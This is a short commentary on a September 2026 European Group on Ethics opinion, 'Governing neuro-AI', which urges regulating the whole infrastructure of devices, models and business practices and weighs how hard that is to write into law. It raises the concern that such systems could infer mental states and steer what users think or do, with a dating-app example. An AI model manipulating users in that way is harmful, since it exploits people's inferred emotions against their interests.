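In the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *Governing neuro-AI* (September 2026), the European Group on Ethics, which advises the European Commission, recommends that governments look beyond individual people's data to the whole "infrastructure" of devices, cloud services, models and business practices. It is concerned that these systems could infer mental states, adapt to each user and influence what the user thinks or does next. A dating app that measured a rejected user's response and then adjusted its offers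 would be a simple example.

The group admits that many of these abilities are still unevenly developed, and asks for rules proportionate to what the technology can do now and what it could plausibly do later. Its approach would draw attention to a company that controls the headset, the model and the advertising, even if each part followed the rules on its own. But an "infrastructure" is much harder to define in a statute than an employer or a sexual-orientation test. The Commission does not have to follow the advice, and would need to turn it into more specific duties before a regulator could enforce them.
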